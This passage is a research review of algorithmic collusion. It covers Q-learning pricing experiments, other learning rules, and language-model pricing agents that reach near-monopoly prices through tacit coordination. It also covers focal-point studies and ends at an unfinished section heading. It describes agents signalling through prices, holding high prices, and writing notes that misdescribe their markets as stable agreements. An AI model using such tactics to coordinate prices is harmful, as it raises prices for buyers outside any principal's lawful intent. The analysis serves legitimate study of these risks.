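Other economists doubt that punishment keeps these prices high. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, attribute them to updating one cell at a time. In their basic market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to make, and buyers will pay up to 10. The sellers care only about the current round's profit, so no threat of later losses can hold a price up. Learners that updated only the cell for the price they had charged still settled far above cost. Prices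 quickly reached the competitive level when learners also worked out what every other price would have earned.

The one-cell learners get stuck because they update only the estimate for the price they just charged. They keep choosing a high price as long as its estimate stays above the others, even if a slightly lower price would earn more. Asker and colleagues found that random experimentation helped only a little, whereas building in that demand falls as price rises helped a great deal. When the sellers valued future profits, even those that evaluated every price ended above the competitive level, though below the one-cell learners. Much of that remaining gap also appeared among sellers with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a rival for undercutting them.

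A related criticism is that the learners explore too little. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. Durmann, Oberlechner and Bichler (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite a result that Q-learners with enough random exploration don't collude at all. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, where profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow. But exploration in that experiment always died out eventually, and whether learners keep testing their prices may matter more than how often they test them at the start.

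Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, answered by distinguishing genuine collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, which rests on a failure to undercut. In a market like Asker and colleagues', with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, they then compared the random exploration of the 2020 experiment with the optimistic initialisation that Asker and colleagues had used. In optimistic initialisation, every cell starts with an estimate that is too high, so each price earns less than expected when the learner tries it, and the learner moves on to another.

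Sellers without memory should price competitively. With optimistic initialisation they settled well above cost, but with random exploration they almost always chose 1.07, the lowest available price that covered cost. Sellers with memory but no concern for the future behaved the same way. Randomly exploring sellers with both memory and concern for the future earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and responded to forced price cuts by cutting their own prices.

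The reply is a good answer to the claim that high prices are always an artefact, since the same learners price competitively when collusion is impossible. It is less conclusive about what the patient sellers have learned. Calvano and colleagues mention Epivent and Lambin's puzzling finding that the learners punish price rises as well as cuts. They note that a grim trigger strategy does the same, but admit that it is strange for trial and error to produce this behaviour.

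Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, followed up on the puzzle by training 1,024 pairs and then freezing their tables. They confirmed the original pattern. After one seller cut its price for one round, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 92% of them. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. A human seller would see that increase as a clear invitation to raise prices, but these rivals responded to it as they did to a cut.

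Their explanation is that the sellers' tables lead back to the same resting point or cycle from almost any prices. In 89% of pairs of sellers, this was true of all 225 possible combinations of prices, so those sellers return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same figure, 92%, and interpreted it as a robust ability to restart cooperation. They had also argued that a system returning mechanically to rest would not respond to a small forced price cut by going even lower, as their learners do. That argument is weak for a lookup table, which can pass through any sequence of prices on its way back. Training still affects the return, since pairs of random tables returned only 70% of the time and took about 14 rounds, compared with 5 for trained pairs.

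Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best plan against each frozen partner, allowing for many successive price changes. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the seller's learned behaviour. The learners were also poor at keeping an arrangement that somebody else enforced. Against a grim trigger that started at a cooperative price, 77% undercut it within four rounds. The table can represent better behaviour, since a hand-written grim trigger fits in the same 225 rows.

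Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that even a clever opponent would have little left to exploit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible, because the earlier calculation checked single departures from the learned behaviour and theirs allows whole plans. Differences in training account for part of the gap. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, but that is a small sample. Going by these results, the learners defend their prices against a brief cut but not against a better-planned deviation, which neither seller ever tries.

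Prices can become high without a mistake or a threat. A no-regret pricing algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best fixed price would have done. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves that if one seller commits to such an algorithm, a second seller that optimises against it will bring prices close to the monopoly level, and can do so without responding to the first seller's prices.

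### Most other learners end near the competitive price

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It therefore matters whether other learning rules behave the same way. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them as a baseline for their experiments with language models. They paired each learner with every other and with a copy of itself, which made 28 markets. Each market ran for 10 million rounds, with ten repetitions. The sellers chose among 21 prices from 0.10 (their cost) to 0.36 (the most buyers would pay), and the seller with the lower price took the whole market.

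Prices ended within the competitive range in 25 of the 28 markets. Two learners settled within 10,000 rounds because they used the rival's price to work out what each of their own prices would have earned. Bandit learners, which learn only from the profit on the price they charged, needed roughly 100,000 to 10 million rounds. PPO, a reinforcement learner, optimizes for cumulative profit and takes the rival's price as an input, but it ended near the competitive level in five of its seven markets, so a long-run objective doesn't produce high prices by itself.

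The clearest exception was UCB, a bandit rule that picks the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. Two copies of UCB kept their prices at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the price ceiling, although either could have nearly doubled its profit by charging slightly less than the other. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it can't have reached these prices by reading the rival's moves. The rule makes no random choices, and two copies probably test the same prices at about the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn.

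These results don't contradict the Q-learning experiments, because Q-learning was not among the seven rules and the goods were identical. But they show that learning from profits doesn't generally lead to high prices, and that one of the exceptions requires no strategy.

### What an agent that reads moves should do differently

A language model in the standard experiment plays 300 rounds, in which a Q-learner could update at most 300 of its 3,375 cells. This kind of trial and error within the game therefore can't explain the high prices that language models reach. Reaching high prices quickly would not by itself show that a model reads its rival's prices as messages, because a model that charges a high price by default would get there just as fast.

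An agent that reads a rival's price changes as signals should respond differently to a rise and a cut. It should follow a rival's first costly price rise within a few rounds, even at a price it has never seen. A settled Q-learner usually lowers its own price in that situation. The agent should also follow a rise by an unfamiliar partner, and keep a cooperative price when a partner is ready to defend it. These responses should weaken or disappear if the experimenter hides the rival's price.

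## The case that agents read moves as messages

A Q-learner learns what follows a price cut by cutting its price many times. A language model's training data already describe price leaders, cartels and price wars, in textbooks, news reports and court records. If the model can apply those descriptions, it can treat the first price rise it sees as an offer to raise prices together, and it can predict, before undercutting anyone, that a rival may retaliate. Two such agents could settle on a high price within a few rounds, communicating only through their prices.

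Models have some relevant knowledge before they enter the market. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales, the agents answered yes all 40 times. Agents in the study also wrote notes warning against price wars, although the prompts never mention price wars. Fish and colleagues think public documents about antitrust, including research papers like their own, could plausibly influence how models set prices, but nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular training documents.

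### The same goal in different words

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They chose it because, of five models they tested on pricing a product with no competitor, only GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs. It relied heavily on the notes it carried from round to round. In a later test, it found the best price in 12 of 12 runs with its notes, but in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

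Pairs of these agents then competed for 300 rounds under one of two prompts, with 21 runs per prompt. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore. The profit prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The sales prompt allows risky or aggressive experiments and says that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

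Prices ended above the Nash price under both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and average profit was 0.55 on the collusion index. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the average price was 1.79 and the average collusion index was 0.43.

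Agents can reach such prices within nine rounds. In an example from Fish and colleagues that used a similar prompt, one agent opened at 1.50 and the other at 3.75, and by round nine both were charging 1.80, for an index of 0.90. But in round six they had charged 2.15 and 2.00, and both prices then fell to 1.80. Agents that open high and gradually lower their prices could follow this path without interpreting each other's prices.

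Wording mattered even more in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, $v$, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. The loser learned the winning bid, and the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won. Competitive bidders bid $v$ and earn nothing. Over 12 runs with each prompt, the agents' average profit was $0.115v$ when the prompt mentioned the savings from low bids and $0.006v$ when it mentioned that high bids were more likely to win. If both had bid almost nothing, each would have averaged $0.5v$, so even the more collusive agents earned less than a quarter of what was available.

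The model and the information were the same under both auction prompts, so the ability to read a rival's moves can't explain the difference by itself. If agents do communicate through moves, the prompt wording would have to change how an agent responds to a move it understands under either prompt.

### Sentences planted in the notes

Fish and colleagues edited the agents' notes to find out whether the notes affect the prices the agents set. They had collected 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the profit prompt. In a typical example, the agent warns against "deep price cuts that could spark price wars".

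The researchers returned to rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence of this kind, erased its other notes, and had it choose its price again. They did this with three different sentences, which gave 3,024 new prices. These were 0.039 higher than the originals on average. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the sales prompt and 0.020 for agents with the profit prompt, perhaps because the profit prompt had already made agents cautious.

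The edit also deleted everything else the agent had written, which might have raised the price by itself. A second experiment largely rules this out. Fish and colleagues made the same edit at the same points, but with four sentences that recommended undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Both experiments erased the old notes, so the erasure can't explain the 0.077 gap between their results, which is about a sixth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

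So what an agent writes about rivalry can change its price. But the planted sentences also include advice on what to do, such as to avoid constantly undercutting the competitor. An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it had no idea how its rival would react. A better test would plant only a prediction, such as that the rival matches every cut, and leave the agent to work out what to charge.

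The test also concerns what an agent expects after its own price cuts, and the notes give less support for the idea that an agent recognises a rival's price rise as an offer. Fish and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by meaning and list the ten most typical of each. In one group about adjusting to the competitor, eight of the ten deal with a rival that raises its price. In most of these, the agent plans to price slightly below the rival, and none describes the rise as an invitation. One agent intended to price "marginally lower so as to capitalize on the potential opportunity". A seller interested only in the current round would do the same. Slight undercutting can still keep prices high, because a price just below a high one is also high.

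### How strongly the agents responded

Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round, using data from after round 100. With the profit prompt, the estimated relation was

$$p_i^{t} = k_i + 0.484\,p_i^{t-1} + 0.103\,p_j^{t-1},$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's price, $p_j$ is its rival's, and $k_i$ is a constant for each agent in each run. With the sales prompt the two coefficients were 0.280 and 0.022. Agents therefore tended to follow their rival's price up and down, and did so more under the prompt that led to higher prices. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

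But the response is very small. According to the profit-prompt estimate, an agent whose rival cuts its price by ten cents cuts its own by one cent in the next round, and eventually by about two cents if the rival keeps its price there. A seller maximizing only its current-round profit would cut by about four cents, because its most profitable price falls from 1.66 to 1.47 as the rival's price falls from 1.92 to 1.47. So weak a response would also not deter a rival from undercutting. If both sellers charged 1.92 and one moved permanently to 1.66, the other would drift down to about 1.87, and the undercutter would earn about 0.39 a round instead of 0.337. The estimate mostly reflects small, routine price changes, so agents might respond more strongly to a large cut, but it gives no evidence that they do.

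If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, agents that give less weight to future profits should charge less. Calvano and colleagues found this with Q-learners. Fish and colleagues tested it by rewriting the sales prompt to state a preference for earlier profits over later ones. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost unchanged, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider it more. The result is only weak evidence against fear of retaliation as the cause of high prices, because the new prompt didn't specify how much less later profits were worth, and collusion in this market can persist even when future profits are heavily discounted.

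The agents adjusted to the kind of rival they faced. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, a profit-prompt agent charged less against a sales-prompt agent than against another profit-prompt agent. It still charged more and earned less than its rival.

### Rivals that follow a simple rule

It is easier to tell what an agent has learned about its rival when the rival is a program with a known rule. Bichler and colleagues ran such experiments in October 2026 or earlier that year, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their main market, which they also used to test learning rules, has 21 possible prices, from 0.10 (the sellers' cost) to 0.36. The cheaper seller gets all 1,000 sales, and sellers with equal prices share them. The agent closest to Fish and colleagues' design, here called the full-history agent, sets one price every round after seeing the last 100 rounds in order, including the rival's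 prices.

One rule raises its price by a step after any sale and lowers it by a step after selling nothing. The full-history agent charged the same price as this rule from round 3 onwards. Each shared sale led the rule to raise its price another step, and the agent's price rose with it. Both reached the ceiling of 0.36 in round 21 and stayed there until the run ended at round 100.

The agent must have raised its price in step with the rule, because copying the rule's last price would not have produced this result. Both sellers set their prices at the same moment, so a copier would have been one step below the rule, taken all the sales and caused the rule to lower its price again. The agent also passed up higher profits. At the ceiling each seller earned 130 a round, while the agent could have earned 247 immediately by pricing one step lower. It could have averaged about 185 by alternating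 between undercutting the rule and matching it.

The agent behaved as if it had recognised a willing partner, but it may only have learned that raising its price after a sale worked. A second copy of the rule would have behaved the same way, because two copies that start from the same price share every sale and raise their prices together. There was also only one run, and the rule could neither make nor accept an offer.

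The agent's play against another rule is harder to explain so simply. This rule always charges one step less than the agent's last price. The agent returned to the ceiling every five rounds and then stepped down ahead of the rule, winning 84% of the profit. The following cycle fits the reported results closely:

| Round of the cycle | Agent's price | Rule's price | Seller that gets the market |
|---|---|---|---|
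| 1 | 0.360 | 0.243 | Rule |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.347 | Agent |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.321 | Agent |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.295 | Agent |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.269 | Agent |

The agent gives up a round's sales by charging 0.36, but the rule then raises its price to 0.347, which the agent can undercut at a good profit. If the agent raised its price for that reason, the increase was an action signal, even though the rule only reacted mechanically. This was also a single run, and it stopped after 86 rounds.

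Bichler and colleagues also ran the full-history agent several times in the logit market. Against a seller fixed at about 1.94, it charged 1.67 on average over three runs, almost exactly the most profitable single-round reply. Against a copy of itself, whose prices were nearly as high as the fixed seller's, it stayed near the monopoly price. The agent therefore took full advantage of a rival that never reacted but held back against one that might. This is evidence that it is sensitive to how a rival behaves, but only indirect evidence that it reads the rival's moves, because an agent that learned quickly from its own profits might also discover that undercutting a fixed seller is safe.

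### Holding a high price and briefly undercutting it

Two full-history agents kept prices high even when the cheaper seller took every sale. The price buyers paid averaged 0.32 over five runs, although either agent could usually have won the whole market by charging a little less.

In several markets where different kinds of agent competed, prices moved in a recurring pattern that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One agent holds a high price, which lets its rival charge almost as much and take the sales. The first agent then briefly undercuts its rival to win buyers back before returning to the high price. The drop might be a warning and the return a renewed offer. But the agent might equally be cutting its price to collect some profit, then going back out of habit to prices that once paid well.

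In the clearest example, a full-history agent competed with one that saw only a summary of its own results, not its rival's price. The summary agent gradually raised its price as it found that it could still sell at higher prices. It charged less than the full-history agent in about three quarters of the last 100 rounds and earned 71% of the profit. The market price averaged 0.26.

When the summary agent could see its rival's price, prices nearly stopped changing. The full-history agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched that price in two thirds of them and went one step lower in the rest, and so earned 66% of the profit. The full-history agent never responded to these cuts, whether or not it read them as breaches of an agreement.

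Other experiments have produced a similar division of roles. For example, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a larger model holding the high price while a smaller one follows.

Each of these mixed markets ran only once, so the details may not recur. Single runs of two larger markets could also mislead. With three full-history agents, prices repeatedly collapsed and recovered, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. With four, attempts to raise the price failed at first, but all of the agents charged 0.36 from round 74. People collude less as sellers are added, and Bichler and colleagues don't claim that the higher prices with four agents than with three show the reverse pattern for agents. They also note that they haven't shown any of these patterns to be equilibria, which would require testing whether an agent could do better against the same rival by departing from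 them.

### Hiding the rival's moves

If agents coordinate by reading each other's prices, making those prices harder to follow should weaken coordination. Bichler and colleagues tested this in the logit market by changing what the full-history agents received or how they replied. They ran each version five times. The price index in the table is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The last column gives the share of notes with wording about the rival, such as retaliation, price wars or undercutting, and a dash means the share wasn't reported.

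| Version | Price index | Notes about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, both prices visible | 0.97 | 98% |
| Agent gives probabilities for 21 prices | 1.07 | 96% |
| Only the last five rounds, 21 prices | 1.13 | – |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 | 45% |
| History summarised | 0.53 | 82% |
| Summarised and hidden | 0.31 | – |
| Summarised and hidden, with probabilities | 0.24 | 3% |
| The same, updated every 50 rounds | 0.14 | – |

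Summarising the history lowered prices in all five runs, while changing only the form of the reply did not. The summary lists the average sales and profit for each price the agent has charged, along with the rival's average price at those times. It leaves out the order of events, so an agent can no longer see that its rival followed its price increase one round later. By contrast, agents that saw only the last five rounds, in order, kept prices as high as before. Both results are what one would expect if agents follow each other's recent moves.

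Hiding the rival's price lowered the average almost as much, but far less reliably. The five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest was within the range of the unchanged agents. When Bichler and colleagues combined hidden prices with summaries, every run again ended below that range.

Hiding a rival's price, though, removes ordinary market data as well as a possible message. Without that data, a seller whose sales fall can't easily tell whether its own price is too high or its rival has become cheaper. Hiding the price also doesn't fully block signals, because a seller that keeps its price constant and suddenly loses buyers can infer that its rival has probably cut its price. The runs with hidden prices therefore can't measure exactly how much the agents gained from reading each other's prices as messages.

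Summaries have the opposite problem, because they make some information easier to use. When profits are listed for each price, an agent may notice that a lower price earns more. The agents with the full history seem to have stopped looking for better prices. In the last 50 rounds they repeated their previous price 92% of the time, although a seller that undercuts near the monopoly price can earn about a fifth more for one round. The agents that had summaries and couldn't see their rival's price kept trying new prices. Their prices may have fallen because they discovered the gains from undercutting, rather than because they had lost a way to communicate.

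The agents' notes are inconclusive. Bichler and colleagues argue that the notes match the prices, since agents with summaries and hidden prices hardly mention the rival and charge the least. But agents with summaries alone still discussed the rival in 82% of their notes, even though their price index had fallen by almost half. Full-history agents in the market with identical goods used words about signalling or resetting prices in 60% of their notes, and often gave the risk of lower prices later as a reason not to undercut. Bichler and colleagues counted such wording by keyword search, which shows how often a subject came up but not whether it influenced the price.

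For one kind of agent, they found a simple account that involves no reading of the rival at all. This agent receives summaries without the rival's price and gives new probabilities every 25 rounds. Copies of it end near the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues imitated it with a rule that gives each price step $k$ a score of roughly

$$S_k = v_k - b\,(k-m)_+ ,$$

where $v_k$ is the recent profit at that price, $m$ is the price step the agent has used most in the last block of rounds, and $b$ penalises each step above it. (The full rule also penalises prices that failed to sell, but the fitted penalty was close to zero.) The rule favours prices with high scores, tries a few slightly higher ones, and otherwise keeps much of its recent pattern. Over 70 games, its final prices differed from the agent's by 0.02 on average.

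The researchers don't think this rule explains the full-history agents, which hold high prices that an agent following the rule would tend to abandon. But they didn't fit a comparable rule to the full-history agents, so a different simple rule might reproduce their behavior equally well.

### Rivals that do not follow

The full-history agent did worst against learners that use the rival's visible price to calculate what each available price would have earned. One of these learners, coin betting, stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent kept returning to the ceiling price for about 200 rounds before it stopped, and both prices then fell to about 0.19.

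Against a similar learner, which uses full-information regret matching, prices fell close to cost within 150 rounds. The agent then abruptly raised its price to the ceiling and kept it there for 45 rounds, but the learner did not follow. The agent gave up little by doing this, because it was making hardly any profit at the lower prices. Each of these results comes from a single run, but in the logit market the agent faced the same type of learner five times, and its price index averaged only 0.04.

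The agent may have been sending signals despite these failures, since a learner that looks only at what each price would have earned can't recognise one. But the failures show that the agent can't bring about high prices alone. A rival has to respond by raising its own price, either because it understands the move or because its own rule happens to lead it to do so.

The 71% share also makes the agent's play against coin betting look worse than it was. The agent averaged 16% of the profit that a single monopolist would have earned, while two sellers sharing the market at the highest competitive price would each have earned 5%, so it did better being undercut at a high price than it would have done competing at a low one. The agent may have read its rival correctly and still found no way to make it share the market.

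## The case that agents coordinate because they share defaults

Two copies of a language model given the same prompt often name the same price, which can look like an agreement even though neither has responded to the other. On this view, agents with similar training coordinate because they default to the same option. They can do this without interpreting each other's moves, or even identifying each other as models.

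The idea dates back to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which introduced focal points to explain how people often coordinate without talking. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Two random guesses would match 1% of the time, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, which makes a match far more likely. Every match pays the same, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer these numbers. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, experiments have firmly established that people coordinate very well on labels in such games.

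How they do it is less clear. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people choose based on shared beliefs about which option others lean towards before thinking about it. In team reasoning, each person looks for the choice that would serve the pair best if both reasoned the same way. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) still described the question as unsettled.

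### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Bardsley and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham under three different instructions. Under "pick", people just chose an option. Under "guess", they predicted what a randomly assigned partner would choose, and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as their partner. People have no reason to try to match under "pick", so those who do match have similar tastes or habits, and any increase in matching under "coordinate" comes from trying to match.

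The coordination index measures how well a group matches. If $n$ people choose among $m$ options, and $n_j$ of them choose option $j$, the index is

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

This index is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If ten people split 6, 3 and 1 among three options, the index is $(30+6+0)/90 = 0.40$. Multiplying by the number of options, $m$, gives a normalised index of 1.2, which can be compared across questions with different numbers of options. The normalised index is about 1 for random choice and $m$ for perfect agreement.

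*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests more than 20 models on the same questions. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. With their answers pooled, the seven models matched one another more often than people did under "pick". Their advantage narrowed under "guess" and "coordinate". They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

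Models from the same family matched more often than models in the mixed group. The table shows the average normalised index for people and for two of the families.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
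| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the "pick" condition, where they had no reason to match, people matched only slightly more often than chance. When they tried to coordinate, their scores rose by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by 8% to 13%. The models therefore matched almost as well without trying to coordinate, as one would expect if they share defaults.

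But some of this agreement may come from the order of the options. The researchers ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders and found that models often choose the first option. A model that always chose the first of five options would have a normalised index of about 2.3 on average, which is higher than people's average under any instruction. Two agents with this habit would match if they saw the options in the same order, but mostly wouldn't if the orders differed.

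On the questions where people did much better than the models, the two groups had different defaults. Asked to coordinate on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among four American states and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models usually chose whichever place was listed first. People chose winning money over winning chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing, but the models chose chocolate most often. When the options were years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number.

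The researchers ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) contains a similar example, in which a model has to match its partner on one of two equally good options, Alpha and Beta. The model recognises a pure coordination game, looks for a Schelling point and settles on Alpha because it comes first. It is deliberately trying to coordinate, but a simple habit of picking the first option would have produced the same choice.

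Adding a short "culture" prompt helped much more than extra reasoning. It told models, for example, that they were from Nottingham and that their partner was a person from there too. With this prompt, the mixed group of models matched or surpassed people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, the normalised index rose to about 4.7 out of 5 because nearly every answer became Saturday night. The prompt gave the players the same frame of reference, and their choices converged without any information passing between them.

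The frame doesn't always lead models to choose what people would. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, while most people chose 2000. When prompted instead to choose the option least like the others, models almost always chose Ontario rather than Florida.

A default also helps only if the partner shares it. When the researchers combined the answers that people and GPT-oss-120B gave under the "coordinate" instruction, the normalised index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

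### When the players' interests conflict

Sellers want to match each other, but each also wants a larger share of the profit. Bargaining Table, the game in which two players assign discs to squares on a board, has a similar conflict because each player wants the discs for itself. In the study, one player was a language model, and the other player's moves came from recorded choices by university students. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer square. A student and a model together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42 points.

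So an obvious rule can settle how agents divide something, as well as how they match each other's choices. In a market with identical sellers, charging the same price could be such a rule, since it divides the buyers equally.

A shared default becomes a disadvantage when the players need to make different choices. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with 13 models in single-round games. They told each model that the other player was the same model, and allowed no messages. Their score is 0 at the Nash benchmark, 1 at the best joint outcome and −1 at the worst.

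Several open-weight models scored above zero in games that reward the same choice but below −0.5 in games that reward different choices. Two copies of the same model probably fail in the latter because they keep choosing the same action. This pattern of scores is strong evidence of shared defaults, because it is hard to explain with a general skill at coordinating.

The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. In a two-action game, copies that choose with the same probabilities pick the same action at least half the time, so these models must have found some way to tell the players apart. They may have used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2". If so, a shared default about what Player 1 does would let the copies make different choices without signalling.

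Both models also beat the benchmark in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Sinishaw and colleagues relate results like this to superrationality, the idea that players who know they reason identically can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. A seller that knew it faced a copy of itself might therefore charge a high price in the first round. But Fish and colleagues don't tell agents in the prompt that their competitor is a program, so superrationality can't easily explain the high prices in those experiments.

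The results for larger groups support this view less well. If every copy makes the same choice, a group of six should match as easily as a pair. Yet in one team game, both teams earned more when their members divided between two actions in similar proportions, and eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below the Nash benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two most capable models out of the team games because of the cost.

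### Whether different models share defaults

Competing sellers may use models from different companies, so this explanation also depends on how similar those models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests and finds that different model families often give very similar answers, sometimes using the same phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extends the comparison to 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

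*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same request tend to score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* uses for convergence. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* itself passed two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of their similarity. Still, sellers who want equal prices must choose the same number, and similar texts can contain different numbers.

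### Opening prices in markets with four sellers

Lee tested pricing directly with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Every market had four sellers, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Of the eleven market compositions, four used a single model, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one used all four. Each had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

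A seller's first price can't be a response to its rivals, because the seller has no history to read yet. Each model supplied 220 sellers over the whole experiment. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, even though the models' replies involved some randomness. Opening prices varied widely among DeepSeek and GPT sellers, averaging 2.74 and 1.87 respectively. Gemini and Claude therefore each had a very consistent default, but the two defaults differed by 0.50.

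The prompt may explain both opening prices. It gave a cost of 1.00 and allowed prices from 0.00 to 5.00. Claude opened at the midpoint of that range, and Gemini opened halfway between the cost and the ceiling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* also found that models favoured central options on the Nottingham questions. Lee didn't vary the limits, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by raising the ceiling to 8.00 and seeing whether the opening prices moved.

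The next table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of those rounds included a price change of more than half a cent.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
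| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Most runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds, typically with all four sellers charging the same price to the cent. Claude markets took 10 to 15 rounds to reach a price between 1.75 and 2.25. DeepSeek markets varied more. Half ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and half ended between 1.6 and 2.2.

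Using the same model was not enough to produce a stable price, as the GPT markets never settled. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The GPT sellers' notes described a rule of staying near rivals' prices and contained no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

### Markets that froze at 3.00

The clearest sign that agents are following a default is a price that benefits nobody. Lee reports that four Gemini markets stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of its Nash profit. The number may be smaller, because Lee also reports that 18 of the 20 Gemini markets earned well above Nash profit, which would leave at most two.

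Even a couple of such markets are hard to explain as successful communication. With all four sellers at 3.00, the demand formula implies that 93% of buyers buy nothing and each seller earns 0.034 a round. If all four moved to the monopoly price, each would earn 0.201. A seller that cut its price to 1.79 alone would have earned 0.543 in that round, about 16 times what it earned at 3.00. The first seller to move towards a better common price usually loses profit by doing so, but here no seller moved even though it would have been very profitable.

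In their notes, the agents called this situation a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had an incentive to leave. Sellers did have an incentive to leave, and they were at that price only because they had opened there. Someone who read only the notes could easily have mistaken these markets for successful tacit agreements.

### When the sellers use different models

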